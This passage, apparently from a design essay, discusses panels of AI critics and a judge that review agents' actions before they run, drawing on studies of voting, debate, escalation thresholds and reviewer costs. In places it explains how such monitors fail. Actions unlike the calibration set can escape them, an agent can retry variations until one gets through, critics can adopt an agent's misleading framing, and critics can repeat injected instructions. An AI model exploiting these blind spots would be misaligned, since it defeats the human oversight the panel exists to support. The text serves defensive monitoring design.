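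*RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) compared taking a majority vote of a model's verdicts with having the model read them all and decide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the better of two answers to each of 350 hard questions from JudgeBench, ten times per question. It then read all ten responses, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and made a final choice. The final choice was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the majority vote, a difference of about three questions. Telling the model to work through each question by explaining the topic to a beginner helped much more, and by itself raised accuracy on a single attempt from 64.6% to 74.0%.

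Morandi also reports that the final choice differed from the majority on 24 questions and was right on 18 of them, which doesn't fit the overall scores. With only two possible answers, 18 right and six wrong would have put the final choice ahead of the majority by 12 questions, or 3.4 percentage points. Morandi counted about five unreadable final choices as wrong, but they explain only part of the discrepancy. So it is uncertain how good the model was at siding with the minority when the minority was right.

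Reading the responses had little chance to help in this experiment, because all ten came from one model looking at the same material, so the final reader had no new evidence to find. But specialist critics give a judge facts to check, such as a list of branches with unmerged work, and one confirmed fact can settle a case whatever the other critics concluded.

### How the judge should read the reports

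The judge needs the user's request and the exact action as well as the reports, to tell whether the critics have described them correctly. It should then check the evidence for each claim in turn, by rereading the user's message, opening the file or rerunning the query. A claim may turn out to be true or false, or the judge may be unable to tell.

The judge bases its verdict on the critics' claims. It refuses an action if it confirms that the action would do serious harm the user did not agree to, even if only one critic reported it. It escalates if it can't settle a serious claim, and approves if every claim is false or trivial. In the branch case, the judge can confirm that there is unmerged work but not that the user meant the server, so it escalates.

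The number of critics who make a claim should matter less than the number of separate pieces of evidence behind it. If three critics say that the user never mentioned the server, and all quote the same message, the judge has one piece of evidence. If one critic quotes the message, another finds a project rule against deleting shared branches, and a third finds that a colleague used one of those branches yesterday, the judge has three. The software that runs the panel can help by merging reports that cite the same evidence and removing the names of the models that wrote them.

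A critic may also make a claim without giving evidence. The judge shouldn't dismiss the claim automatically, since it may be true, but should try to verify it before giving it any weight. A critic that reads web pages or tool results may repeat an attacker's instructions in its report, so the software should clearly mark quoted text as material to examine, not as instructions.

### Deciding before reading the critics

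There is a good argument for having the judge write down a provisional verdict, with reasons, before it reads the critics' reports. It would base this verdict on the request and the action alone. If it then changed its mind, it would have to name the claim that changed it. This gives the panel one opinion that the critics have not influenced, and a record of how often the reports change the verdict. On cases with known answers, the record also shows how often they change it for the better.

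The drawback is that the judge may stick to a view it formed on poor evidence. It doesn't learn that some branches hold unmerged work until it reads the reversibility critic's report. The provisional verdict should therefore serve only as a record and not count toward the final verdict.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* supports part of this argument. It explains that judges who score separately before their scores are combined may reveal disagreement and reduce one judge's particular errors, while judges who deliberate may converge on a wrong answer. But it concerns judges of equal standing, not one judge who reads critics' reports. A direct test would give the same judge the same reports, with and without having it record its own view first, and compare the miss and false-alarm rates.

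A study of academic peer review shows how much the reports themselves can matter. In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The process followed the stages of a real conference: separate reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among the reviewers, and a decision by an area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

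According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), nine AI models acted as area chairs, deciding whether to accept conference papers based on their reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. After reading AI reviews, all nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but most rejected it when given the human reviews instead. A tenth model would probably have helped little with papers like this, because the nine already agreed.

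However, the comparison favours the human reviews, because the people who made the real decisions had read them. Anyone else who reads those reviews is therefore more likely to reach the same decision, and some of the gap would probably remain even if the AI reviews were just as good. A conference's decision may also be wrong.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, covering 119 medical articles, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were written by AI, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five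 of seven criteria.

Good individual reviews can still make a poor panel if they resemble each other, as Wei and colleagues found. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' did. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, and all eight models together scored papers only about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their pooled reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, although this measure doesn't count problems that only the models noticed.

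When the models saw one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored the reviewers' independence and improved the panel's scores. A judge that receives several AI reports should therefore examine the action itself for faults that none of them mentions, and it will probably do this better before reading the reports, since they can draw its attention elsewhere.

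### When to escalate

When disagreements among critics are escalated to a person, that person sees the critics' individual errors, most of which are false alarms, but never the errors that all the critics share. Suppose the five critics with the shared opinion approve an action when nobody flags it, escalate when exactly one does, and refuse when two or more do. Out of 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, a person would receive about 559, fewer than two of them harmful. About 12 other harmful actions would go through because all five critics approved them.

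A better approach is to have the judge give each action a risk score and to set a threshold using cases with known answers. The panel approves actions that score below the threshold and escalates or refuses the rest. For example, a designer who wants the panel to approve at most 5% of harmful actions can run it on 99 actions known to be harmful and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 5%.

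This holds for any score, even a useless one. If a score can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones, the panel would approve only about 5% of the harmless ones too. The user would be just as safe but would have to review nearly every action. The method therefore suits the weak but trustworthy overseers that Overman and Bayati discuss in *Calibrating Conservatism*.

The designer needs at least 19 harmful cases to guarantee that the panel approves no more than 5% of harmful actions, and at least 99 to guarantee no more than 1%. These guarantees hold on average over all the sets of cases the designer might have collected, so with any one set the panel may approve more. To be 95% sure that the panel will approve no more than 5% of harmful actions, the designer needs 59 harmful cases and a threshold at the lowest score among them.

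*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) applies this stricter kind of guarantee to models that choose the better of two chatbot answers. A cheap model chooses when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the question to a stronger one. The guarantee covers how often the models agree with people on the questions they do answer. Such a guarantee would be of little use for agents, because when one action in 100 is harmful, a panel that approves everything is right 99% of the time. The designer needs a guarantee that covers only the harmful actions.

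All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the ones used for calibration. If the designer calibrated the panel on obviously dangerous commands, the guarantee does not extend to ambiguous requests. An attacker who learns what the panel overlooks will produce actions unlike any in the calibration set, and a new version of the agent may do so too. Replacing a critic or rewording its instructions changes the scores, so the designer has to set the threshold again. The 5% also applies to each action separately, so an agent that keeps trying variations has more chances to get one through.

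Designers can also invalidate the guarantee by accident. If they try several panels on the same 99 cases and keep the one that looks best, they have partly selected for luck and need fresh cases to set the threshold. Wrong labels can also invalidate the guarantee. If designers treat users' past approvals as proof that actions were harmless, the calibration set will omit the harmful actions that people find hard to spot.

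Even a valid guarantee covers only what the panel approves by itself. Suppose the panel approves 5% of harmful actions, refuses 60% and escalates 35% to people. If people block only 14% of the actions they receive, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, about 35% of all the harmful actions still go ahead, 5% approved by the panel and about 30% by people.

People's time is also scarce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites reporting by Anthropic that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. According to the same paper, between 0.001% and 0.01% of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents went to further review. Those figures concern monitoring inside the companies, where a flag doesn't hold up an action, but they suggest how little a person can review. A panel that escalated 559 actions in every 10,000 would soon bring back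 the approval fatigue it was meant to relieve. It should escalate only serious claims that the judge can't settle, and ask the person a question they can answer, such as whether they meant the branches on the server.

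## Whether to let the reviewers argue, and for how many rounds

In the panel described so far, each critic writes its report alone and then the judge decides. A designer can add further rounds, as many as the budget allows, in which each critic reads the other reports and may revise its own.

A second round can bring new evidence into the case, or it can merely change how readily the critics object. Suppose the authorisation critic in the branch-deletion case reports that "clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server. The reversibility critic, which has access to the repository, reads this and checks whether the user has any old branches on their own machine. If there are none, the user almost certainly meant the server, and the second round has found evidence relevant to the verdict that the first round missed.

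Now suppose the security critic, which had found nothing wrong, reads two alarming reports and changes its own verdict to "risky". It has lowered its threshold for objecting without learning anything about secrets or safeguards. If critics often do this, the panel will catch more harmful actions but also block more harmless ones. A designer can get much the same effect without a second round by requiring fewer flags for a refusal.

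### Three copies of one model

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tried to separate these two effects in a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that judged whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. One copy played a skeptic who looked for contradictions and gaps, another an advocate who accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and the third a domain expert who checked names, quantities and coverage. All three saw the same evidence, gave separate verdicts, read one another's arguments and could then revise their verdicts. A fixed rule then took the majority verdict.

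The table compares the panel with a single judge on six datasets. The last two columns show how the panel changed the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected.

| Dataset | Single judge | Panel | Difference (points) | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
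| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are too large to attribute to chance. None of them isolates the effect of debate, because the single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model from the one in the panel. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on three of the datasets, the panel scored lower on all three. On VitaminC, the reasoning model scored 90.9%, and Ji reports that the panel scored 1.3 points lower. That would put the panel at 89.6%, but the table lists it at 85.3%, so its score may have changed between the two comparisons.

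Ji interprets the last two columns as a shift in the panel's threshold for accepting claims. That fits RAGTruth and WiCE, where the panel rejected more of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It does not fit VitaminC well, where the stronger model is a more likely cause. The panel gained 18 points on VitaminC's supported claims and lost only about one on the unsupported ones. A lower threshold alone should have made it accept more of the unsupported claims too.

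Comparing the panel's two rounds gives better evidence. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from what the agents had already written, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The median was 0.068, so the typical argument mostly repeated the first round, though some added something new.

The agents' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which agent was right. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect second-round verdict, the correct one had the higher confidence about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, less often than those between 0.6 and 0.7. An agent would therefore gain little by deferring to the most confident of the others.

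Giving the agents roles did not make them independent either. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.67 across all the datasets, so by the earlier formula the three agents were worth about 1.3 independent votes. The skeptic differed most from the others, but the advocate and the domain expert erred together so often that they regularly outvoted it. The skeptic could veto a claim only when there was no majority.

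Ji also rewrote the agents' instructions in seven ways. The best version fixed seven of 120 test cases, all ones where the panel had previously abstained, and spoiled none. The panel got 49 of the 120 wrong under every version.

One result does favour discussion. On WiCE, the panel scored 83.6% when its agents could read the full record of the previous round and 78.8% when Ji hid it from them. Both conditions used the same model, so this is a fairer test of communication than the comparison with GPT-5 mini. However, it covers only one dataset, and hiding the record also removes each agent's access to its own earlier reasoning.

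### Why similar agents may gain nothing by talking

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate among similar models. It represents an agent's belief as a bag of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers a question by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own.

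Suppose each of three agents starts with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 70% of the time. On average, 2.1 of the three answers it sees are right. After adding them, it has an average of 9.1 balls for the right answer out of 13, which is still 70%. In general, if an agent has n balls, a share p of them for the right answer, and sees m answers from agents like itself, its expected share afterwards is:

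(n × p + m × p) / (n + m) = p

In any one debate, the share rises to 77% if all three answers were right and falls to 54% if all three were wrong. These changes cancel out on average, so another round leaves an agent no more likely to be right than before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

A vote taken after the discussion is slightly less accurate than one taken before it, because the three agents have added the same answers to their bags and are now more likely to be wrong together. In this example, the majority is right 78.4% of the time before they talk and 78.0% afterwards.

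The result depends on agents counting answers without judging them, so a wrong answer adds one ball, just as a right one does. If right answers come with better arguments, and agents can recognise a better argument, right answers will count for more and accuracy will rise with each round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the model to agents that weight answers by stated confidence. It proves that expected accuracy improves if confidence correlates with correctness, which it barely did in Ji's panel.

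The proof also assumes that each agent listens to agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Otherwise, debate should on average make an agent more accurate if its peers are stronger and less accurate if they are weaker.

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, one copy alone averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a majority vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

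Much of voting's lead over debate with the Qwen model comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of open debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting. With the Llama model, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded. So debate seems to range from useless to mildly harmful in these tests, apart from one large failure on sums that most of the copies had got right by themselves.

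They also tried an arrangement in which a central agent reads the others' answers and writes the next one, much as a committed judge does. With Qwen2.5-7B, this arrangement averaged 65.5% after two rounds, which was lower than a single copy of the model working alone. The result is a reason to be wary of weak judges, although any model a designer would now choose for the job is far more capable than this 7-billion-parameter one.

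To see what debate could achieve at best, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. Average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. Agents evidently reach right answers and later abandon them, though part of this gain comes from having more attempts at each question. The best substitutes without an answer key were to have agents keep an answer that matched the majority, or sometimes adopt the majority's answer. These methods averaged at most 76.3%, no better than voting before the debate.

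### More reviewers or more rounds

In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents read articles of the Japanese Civil Code and decided whether a statement follows from them. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose modestly as the number of agents increased from two to five, and fell as the number of debate rounds increased from one to five.

One of their debates shows how another round can do harm. Three agents were judging the statement that a creditor who holds real estate as security pays its management costs "unless the contract provides otherwise". All three correctly accepted it in the first round. In the second, one agent objected that there was nothing about contracts in the article, the other two agreed, and all three ended up wrong. The agents had instructions to critique earlier answers, which encourages objections even when there is nothing to object to.

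Debate as a whole still helped some models. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with several methods that use no debate, including a majority vote of three separate answers. Over 264 questions, the better form of debate scored higher than the best of these methods by 6.4 points with Qwen3-8B and 4.9 points with Qwen3-30B, but lower by 1.4 points with Qwen3-32B and 4.6 points with Llama3.1-8B. The vote was probably a weak baseline, because the models ran with little randomness and three answers from one model would have been nearly identical, whereas the debating agents each had a different expert role.

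Argument contributed little to the two successes that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail. In one, a single model had overlooked an exception at the end of an article. In the other, it had read one article and missed a second that completed the reasoning. In both cases, the first agent on the panel to speak found the answer, and the others agreed. Critics writing separate reports would have found the same answer without any discussion.

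*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested debate on the task of judging answers. Sixteen small models, of at most 14 billion parameters, marked answers as correct or incorrect with a reference answer in view. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three, deciding by majority vote, 89.61%. In the debates, three agents gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. No debate beat its strongest member. The reported losses were 0.69 and 0.77 points for debates among copies of one model, and 3.29 points for the best debate among different models.

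Comparing a panel with its best member is a harsh test, as noted earlier, but not when the panel consists of copies of one model. Those copies did worse after arguing than the model does alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to discuss, so an agent that had been right can adopt another's confident wrong verdict. They limit this conclusion to their own debate procedure and to yes-or-no verdicts.

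Such caution is sensible. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that most researchers had adopted the same few designs by convention, without comparing them systematically. Every debate combines about a dozen design decisions, so two studies of "debate" may have tested quite different things. Still, extra rounds have done harm across several tasks, which matches what Wei and colleagues saw in conference reviewing, where the models' ratings converged without becoming more accurate.

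### A critic who knows more than the judge

The best evidence for debate comes from a different arrangement, in which a strong model produces an answer, a second instance of that model criticises it, and a weaker model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require a model to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A program could check every answer, so it was clear when the judge was right.

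They gave the judge the same proposed answer in four formats:

- the answer alone
- the answer, followed by two rounds in which the model that wrote it defends it
- the answer and the critic's opening statement, which agrees or disagrees with it
- a full debate, in which the proposer and the critic each speak twice

The critic could not switch sides later. The judge's score was the average of how well it identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones (macro-F1), so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The table shows the gain in points from adding a critic.

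| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Critic's opening, compared with the answer alone | Full debate, compared with the proposer's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | −0.2 |

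The gains in the first three rows are large, and the differences in the last two could be chance. In the successful pairings, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. With the Gemini models, the judge wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3% of all cases after hearing only the proposer and in 8.3% after a full debate. It rarely rejected a right answer in either format. For a panel that reviews agents, that would mean far fewer missed errors and few extra false alarms.

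Almost all of this came from the critic's opening statement, which was an independent critique. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases, and those speeches made no measurable difference to its score.

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either, at least for code. Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second proposer, so the judge saw two answers, each with its own defence. The larger Qwen judge did no better than with one proposer, and the smaller judge did worse.

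A critic seems to help when it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone, and when the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. The pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a general rule.

One programming problem shows how a critic can help a judge find a bug. The program had to build a tree (a branching structure of linked points) whose branches add up to a requested total, but it accepted some totals too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge reran the problem's sample inputs, saw correct results and approved the program. The critic then argued that the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, tried three points with a total of 3, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

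The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic pointed out that the program fails when its input is zero, and the judge dismissed this by describing a line for handling zero that the program does not contain. Among its correct verdicts, this judge did its own checking 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer and 31% of the time in full debates. It appears to have treated the critic's argument as something to summarise, when it should have tested the claim.

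The gain also shrinks when the judge improves. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was already acting as proposer and critic. Debate's advantage over hearing only the proposer's defence fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt reduced the advantage to 7.3 points with the smaller judge and to 1.9 points, which could be chance, with the larger one. The judge's score after a full debate stayed at about 84% throughout, while its score without a critic rose. Critics should therefore add much less when the judge is as capable as they are, unless they have evidence that the judge lacks.

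### When a critic adopts the agent's framing

Critics in this study made most of their mistakes by agreeing with wrong answers rather than inventing faults. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label the reasoning in samples of these mistakes. In 85% to 100% of the sampled mistakes, the critic had adopted the proposer's rule or way of dividing up the problem and checked that the answer followed from it, without checking whether it fitted the task. No person checked the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

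Judges made the same mistake. In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output consists of four copies of the input, some of them mirrored. A judge who heard only the proposer checked the cells the proposer had already explained, found they matched, and approved a grid with 165 wrong cells. One of the worked examples contradicts the claim, but the judge didn't check that example. In the full debate, the critic objected to the repeated copies and then dropped the objection. The judge returned to the objection, checked it against all five worked examples, and correctly rejected the answer.

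An agent that wants to delete branches could mislead its critics similarly. If it describes the twelve branches as "stale", a critic may check that each has had no changes for months and approve the deletion without asking whether the user wanted stale branches deleted from the server. Extra rounds are unlikely to help, because critics who have all accepted the same description have nothing to disagree about. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its reviewer, which removes one source of such framing. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the judge compare the proposer's account with the critic's and name the check that would best distinguish between them.

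Rebuttals can also entrench a mistake. In another puzzle, the critic worked out the correct rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its accusation without rereading the grid.

### Opposed incentives and unequal knowledge

Ji's agents, and those of Choi and colleagues, had no reason to disagree and no information to share with one another. In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, by contrast, the debaters win by defeating each other, and they know more than the judge.

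Assigning a critic to argue against the agent matters most if the agent is hiding something, because the critic's task is to find what the agent left out. Models told to reach a common answer can complete their task by agreeing on a wrong one. But a critic that must object may invent faults in sound work, and since most of what agents do is harmless, its objections would be wrong most of the time.

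Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree. Their code prompts described the review as collaborative and warned the critic that it would lose if it objected to a correct solution. The critic wrongly disagreed in under 2% of cases on the puzzles and in 3% to 11% on code. These results therefore support having an independent checker but provide little evidence about whether opposition helps. The models were also not trained to win debates. Telling a model in a prompt that it can lose is a much weaker incentive than rewarding it for winning over thousands of training rounds, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

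There is more support for debate when the participants have unequal knowledge. In the earlier experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, and debate helped the judge answer questions about it. The advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage too, because debate had partly been a way to deliver evidence. Similarly, one critic in the branch case can query the repository and another has read the agent's tool results, so unlike three copies of one model reading the same page, they have information to give the judge and perhaps each other.

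### When to hold another round

The critics should write their first reports separately. The panel should hold another round only if those reports conflict or someone can fetch evidence that would settle an open question.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, tested a similar rule on answering questions. Two models from different companies, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, answered separately and debated only if they disagreed. If the debate stalled, the system asked several more agents to vote. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it worked out as follows:

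| How the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The models agreed at once | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| The models agreed after debating | 14.3% | 64.3% |
| Other agents voted | 5.6% | 62.2% |

Debating every question took twice the computation and gave almost the same overall accuracy, 86.4% compared with 86.3%. Debate helped somewhat where the two models disagreed. When Liu and colleagues went straight to a vote instead, accuracy fell to 83.6% on MMLU but barely changed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Longer debates did not help on GPQA. Accuracy was 55.1% with a limit of two rounds, 54.0% with four and 50.0% with six, though GPQA is small enough that these gaps amount to a few questions.

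Ji found weaker support for debating only selected cases. On WiCE, debating every case led to a loss of about 2 points, while debating only the 5% of cases that a statistical model predicted would benefit most led to a gain of 0.6. In a small live test, a similar rule used 24% to 45% fewer tokens without a detectable loss of accuracy.

The first reports can agree and still be wrong. In the MMLU test, nearly half of the system's errors came from questions on which the two models had agreed immediately. A panel that argues only about its disagreements won't revisit such errors, so the judge still has to examine the action for itself.

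Critics with different jobs can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. They conflict only when they make incompatible claims about the same fact, such as whether a branch contains unmerged work. The judge should then send only that question to the critic whose tools can answer it.

Nobody has tested this kind of second round on agents' actions. The closest evidence is Farrag's study of design reviews, in which a repeat review was far more useful when it came with the missing conversation.

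If the panel holds a second round, the judge should see both versions of every report. A critic that withdraws an objection should have to cite the fact that persuaded it. Otherwise the judge should treat the objection as still open, as the judge in the grid puzzle did. If a round produces no new fact, there is little reason to hold another. The judge should then decide on what it has, or escalate the question the critics could not settle.

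## Deciding how many reviewers to pay for

Each extra critic usually catches less than the one before it but costs about the same. At some point, the next one costs more than the harm it prevents. That point depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful, how much damage a miss does, and what the existing critics catch.

### The price of one review

If every critic writes in every round and one judge then decides, the number of model calls is:

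calls = critics × rounds + 1

A panel of five critics and one judge takes six calls with one round of criticism and 11 with two. Second-round calls also cost more because each critic reads the other four reports. The judge's work grows with the number of claims it checks. Anthropic's guide *Code Review* describes a service in which specialists examine a code change and a further step verifies their findings. It gives an average price of $15 to $25 per review, which rises with the number of issues to verify.

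The choice of model can affect cost more than the number of calls does. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a panel of five judges cost $0.064 per question with leading models and $0.0019 with small ones, but the small models' verdicts differed too much from the leading models' to replace them.

Critics in the same round can run at the same time, so a round takes as long as its slowest critic. For example, the system in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs three checks simultaneously before each tool call. But a second round can't start until the first has finished, and the judge has to wait for both, so the delay is about one call per round, plus one for the judge.

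In *Safety Sentry* (2026), the agent took 3.75 seconds per step and the model reviewing it took 1.57 seconds. At that speed, a panel would add 3.1 seconds to every step with one round, and 4.7 seconds with two, more than doubling the agent's running time. A small model trained for the job can be faster. The one in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per call, about 7% of the total task time. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports at most 0.6 seconds per task for reviewers of this kind and 9.7 seconds for one that uses debate. Anthropic's code review takes 20 minutes on average, which is acceptable for a code change that would wait for a colleague anyway but not for a shell command.

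False alarms cost time too, sometimes only the agent's and sometimes a person's. In their work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues value each finding a reviewer might report as:

chance it is correct × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct finding saves $10, checking any finding costs $2, and a false alarm costs another $2. A finding with a 50% chance of being correct is worth $2 on average, so the reviewer should report it. One with a 20% chance loses $1.60 on average, so the reviewer should leave it out.

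OpenAI deliberately lets its code reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. If users switch the reviewer off, it catches no bugs, and the missed bugs can cost more than all the calls to the reviewer.

### When another critic pays for itself

Another critic is worth adding if:

fall in miss rate × frequency of harmful actions × harm per miss > price of the call + added false alarms × cost of each

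In an invented example, one action in 1,000 is harmful and each miss does $5,000 of damage. Adding a critic costs $0.05 per action for the call, plus $0.02 for false alarms (one more per 100 actions, at $2 each), or $0.07 in total. Lowering the miss rate by 10 percentage points would prevent $0.50 of harm per action (0.10 × 0.001 × $5,000), about seven times the critic's cost, while lowering it by one point would prevent only $0.05, less than the critic costs. The critic breaks even if it lowers the miss rate by 1.4 points.

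A second round with five critics adds five calls, which cost $0.25. To be worth that, it would have to lower the miss rate by five percentage points, even if it caused no false alarms.

The relevant fall is in the whole panel's miss rate, which may be much smaller than the share of harmful actions the new critic catches by itself. Take the five critics with the shared opinion from the earlier example, each of which catches 70% of harmful actions. If one flag is enough to block an action, the same prices give:

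| Critic added | Fall in the panel's miss rate | Harm prevented per action | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 12.8 points | $0.64 | $0.07 |
| Third | 3.8 points | $0.19 | $0.07 |
| Fourth | 1.2 points | $0.06 | $0.07 |
| Fifth | 0.3 points | $0.02 | $0.07 |

The designer should stop at three critics, even though the fifth is as good as the first. If a miss cost $50,000, all five would be worth paying for. In real panels, the benefit of each added judge also declines, because the number of effective votes has a ceiling. In the panel Kohli tested, the sixth to ninth judges together added only 0.22 of an effective vote, and Acharya and colleagues found that returns flattened at about three judges.

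Extra critics are harder to justify when harmful actions are rare. With the invented figures, a critic that lowers the miss rate by 10 points catches one more harmful action per 10,000 actions checked and raises about 100 more false alarms. If one action in 100 were harmful, the same critic would catch ten more, with about the same number of false alarms.

*The More the Better?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a review of 300 financial memos. On most of the models tested, a team of specialists caught more defects than a single agent but also raised more false alarms. The paper then estimates the total harm from errors if 2% of the items checked had a defect. A majority vote of three runs did the least harm as long as a miss was less than roughly 15 to 55 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. The team never did the least harm of the five arrangements, even when a miss was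 200 times as bad. The paper's way of counting false alarms probably overstates the harm from the team's errors.

Sometimes even one careful review costs more than it can save. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection on payments by AI agents, where the median payment is $0.007. If a person's review costs $1, running the detector over the test payments costs $138 to protect $18. Even at ten cents per review, the detector costs more than the payments are worth. It breaks even when the median payment is about $0.05. Below that, it isn't worth having a person review individual payments, but a person could review an agent once it has made enough suspicious ones.

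### Spending the money on one reviewer

A designer should also compare adding another critic with other ways of spending the same money. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had models score four answers, one of them known to be best, to each of 1,753 questions. GPT-5.4 picked the best answer 71.7% of the time. Telling it in one added sentence what mattered for that type of question raised this to 74.7% at almost no cost. Averaging eight scores per answer raised it to 81.5% at five times the cost, and most of the improvement came from the first three scores.

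However, Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as a wrong answer. Averaging cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5%, a larger change than the gain in accuracy, so the whole gain could have come from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong choices. A reviewer that must approve or refuse an action has no ties to break, so running it several times would probably help less.

Another option is to give one reviewer more computation. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much OpenAI's code reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. Limiting computation hurt the reviewer's performance more when a model had written the code, which is the relevant case for checking agents.

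Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a panel is excessive when ordinary code can settle the question, such as whether a file exists or a test passed. In the branch-deletion case, a simple query can find which branches hold unmerged work. A panel of models guessing at this would cost more and be less reliable.

### Measuring what each judge adds

To apply the cost test, a designer has to know what a new judge would contribute beyond the judges already on the panel. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, estimate this from an audit set, a collection of cases with known correct verdicts. For a panel that reviews an agent's actions, their procedure would work like this:

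1. Run every candidate judge on the audit set. Divide the cases into one part for learning, one for choosing judges and one for a final test.
2. For each combination of verdicts the current panel can give, find the share of learning cases with that combination that were really harmful. Use this share as the predicted chance of harm.
3. On the cases for choosing judges, average the squared difference between the prediction and the truth (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Zhu and colleagues call this average the risk.
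4. Try each remaining judge in turn and record how far the risk falls when it joins, minus a charge for its cost.
5. Add the judge that gives the largest fall, provided the fall exceeds a threshold, and go back to step 2. If no judge exceeds the threshold, stop.
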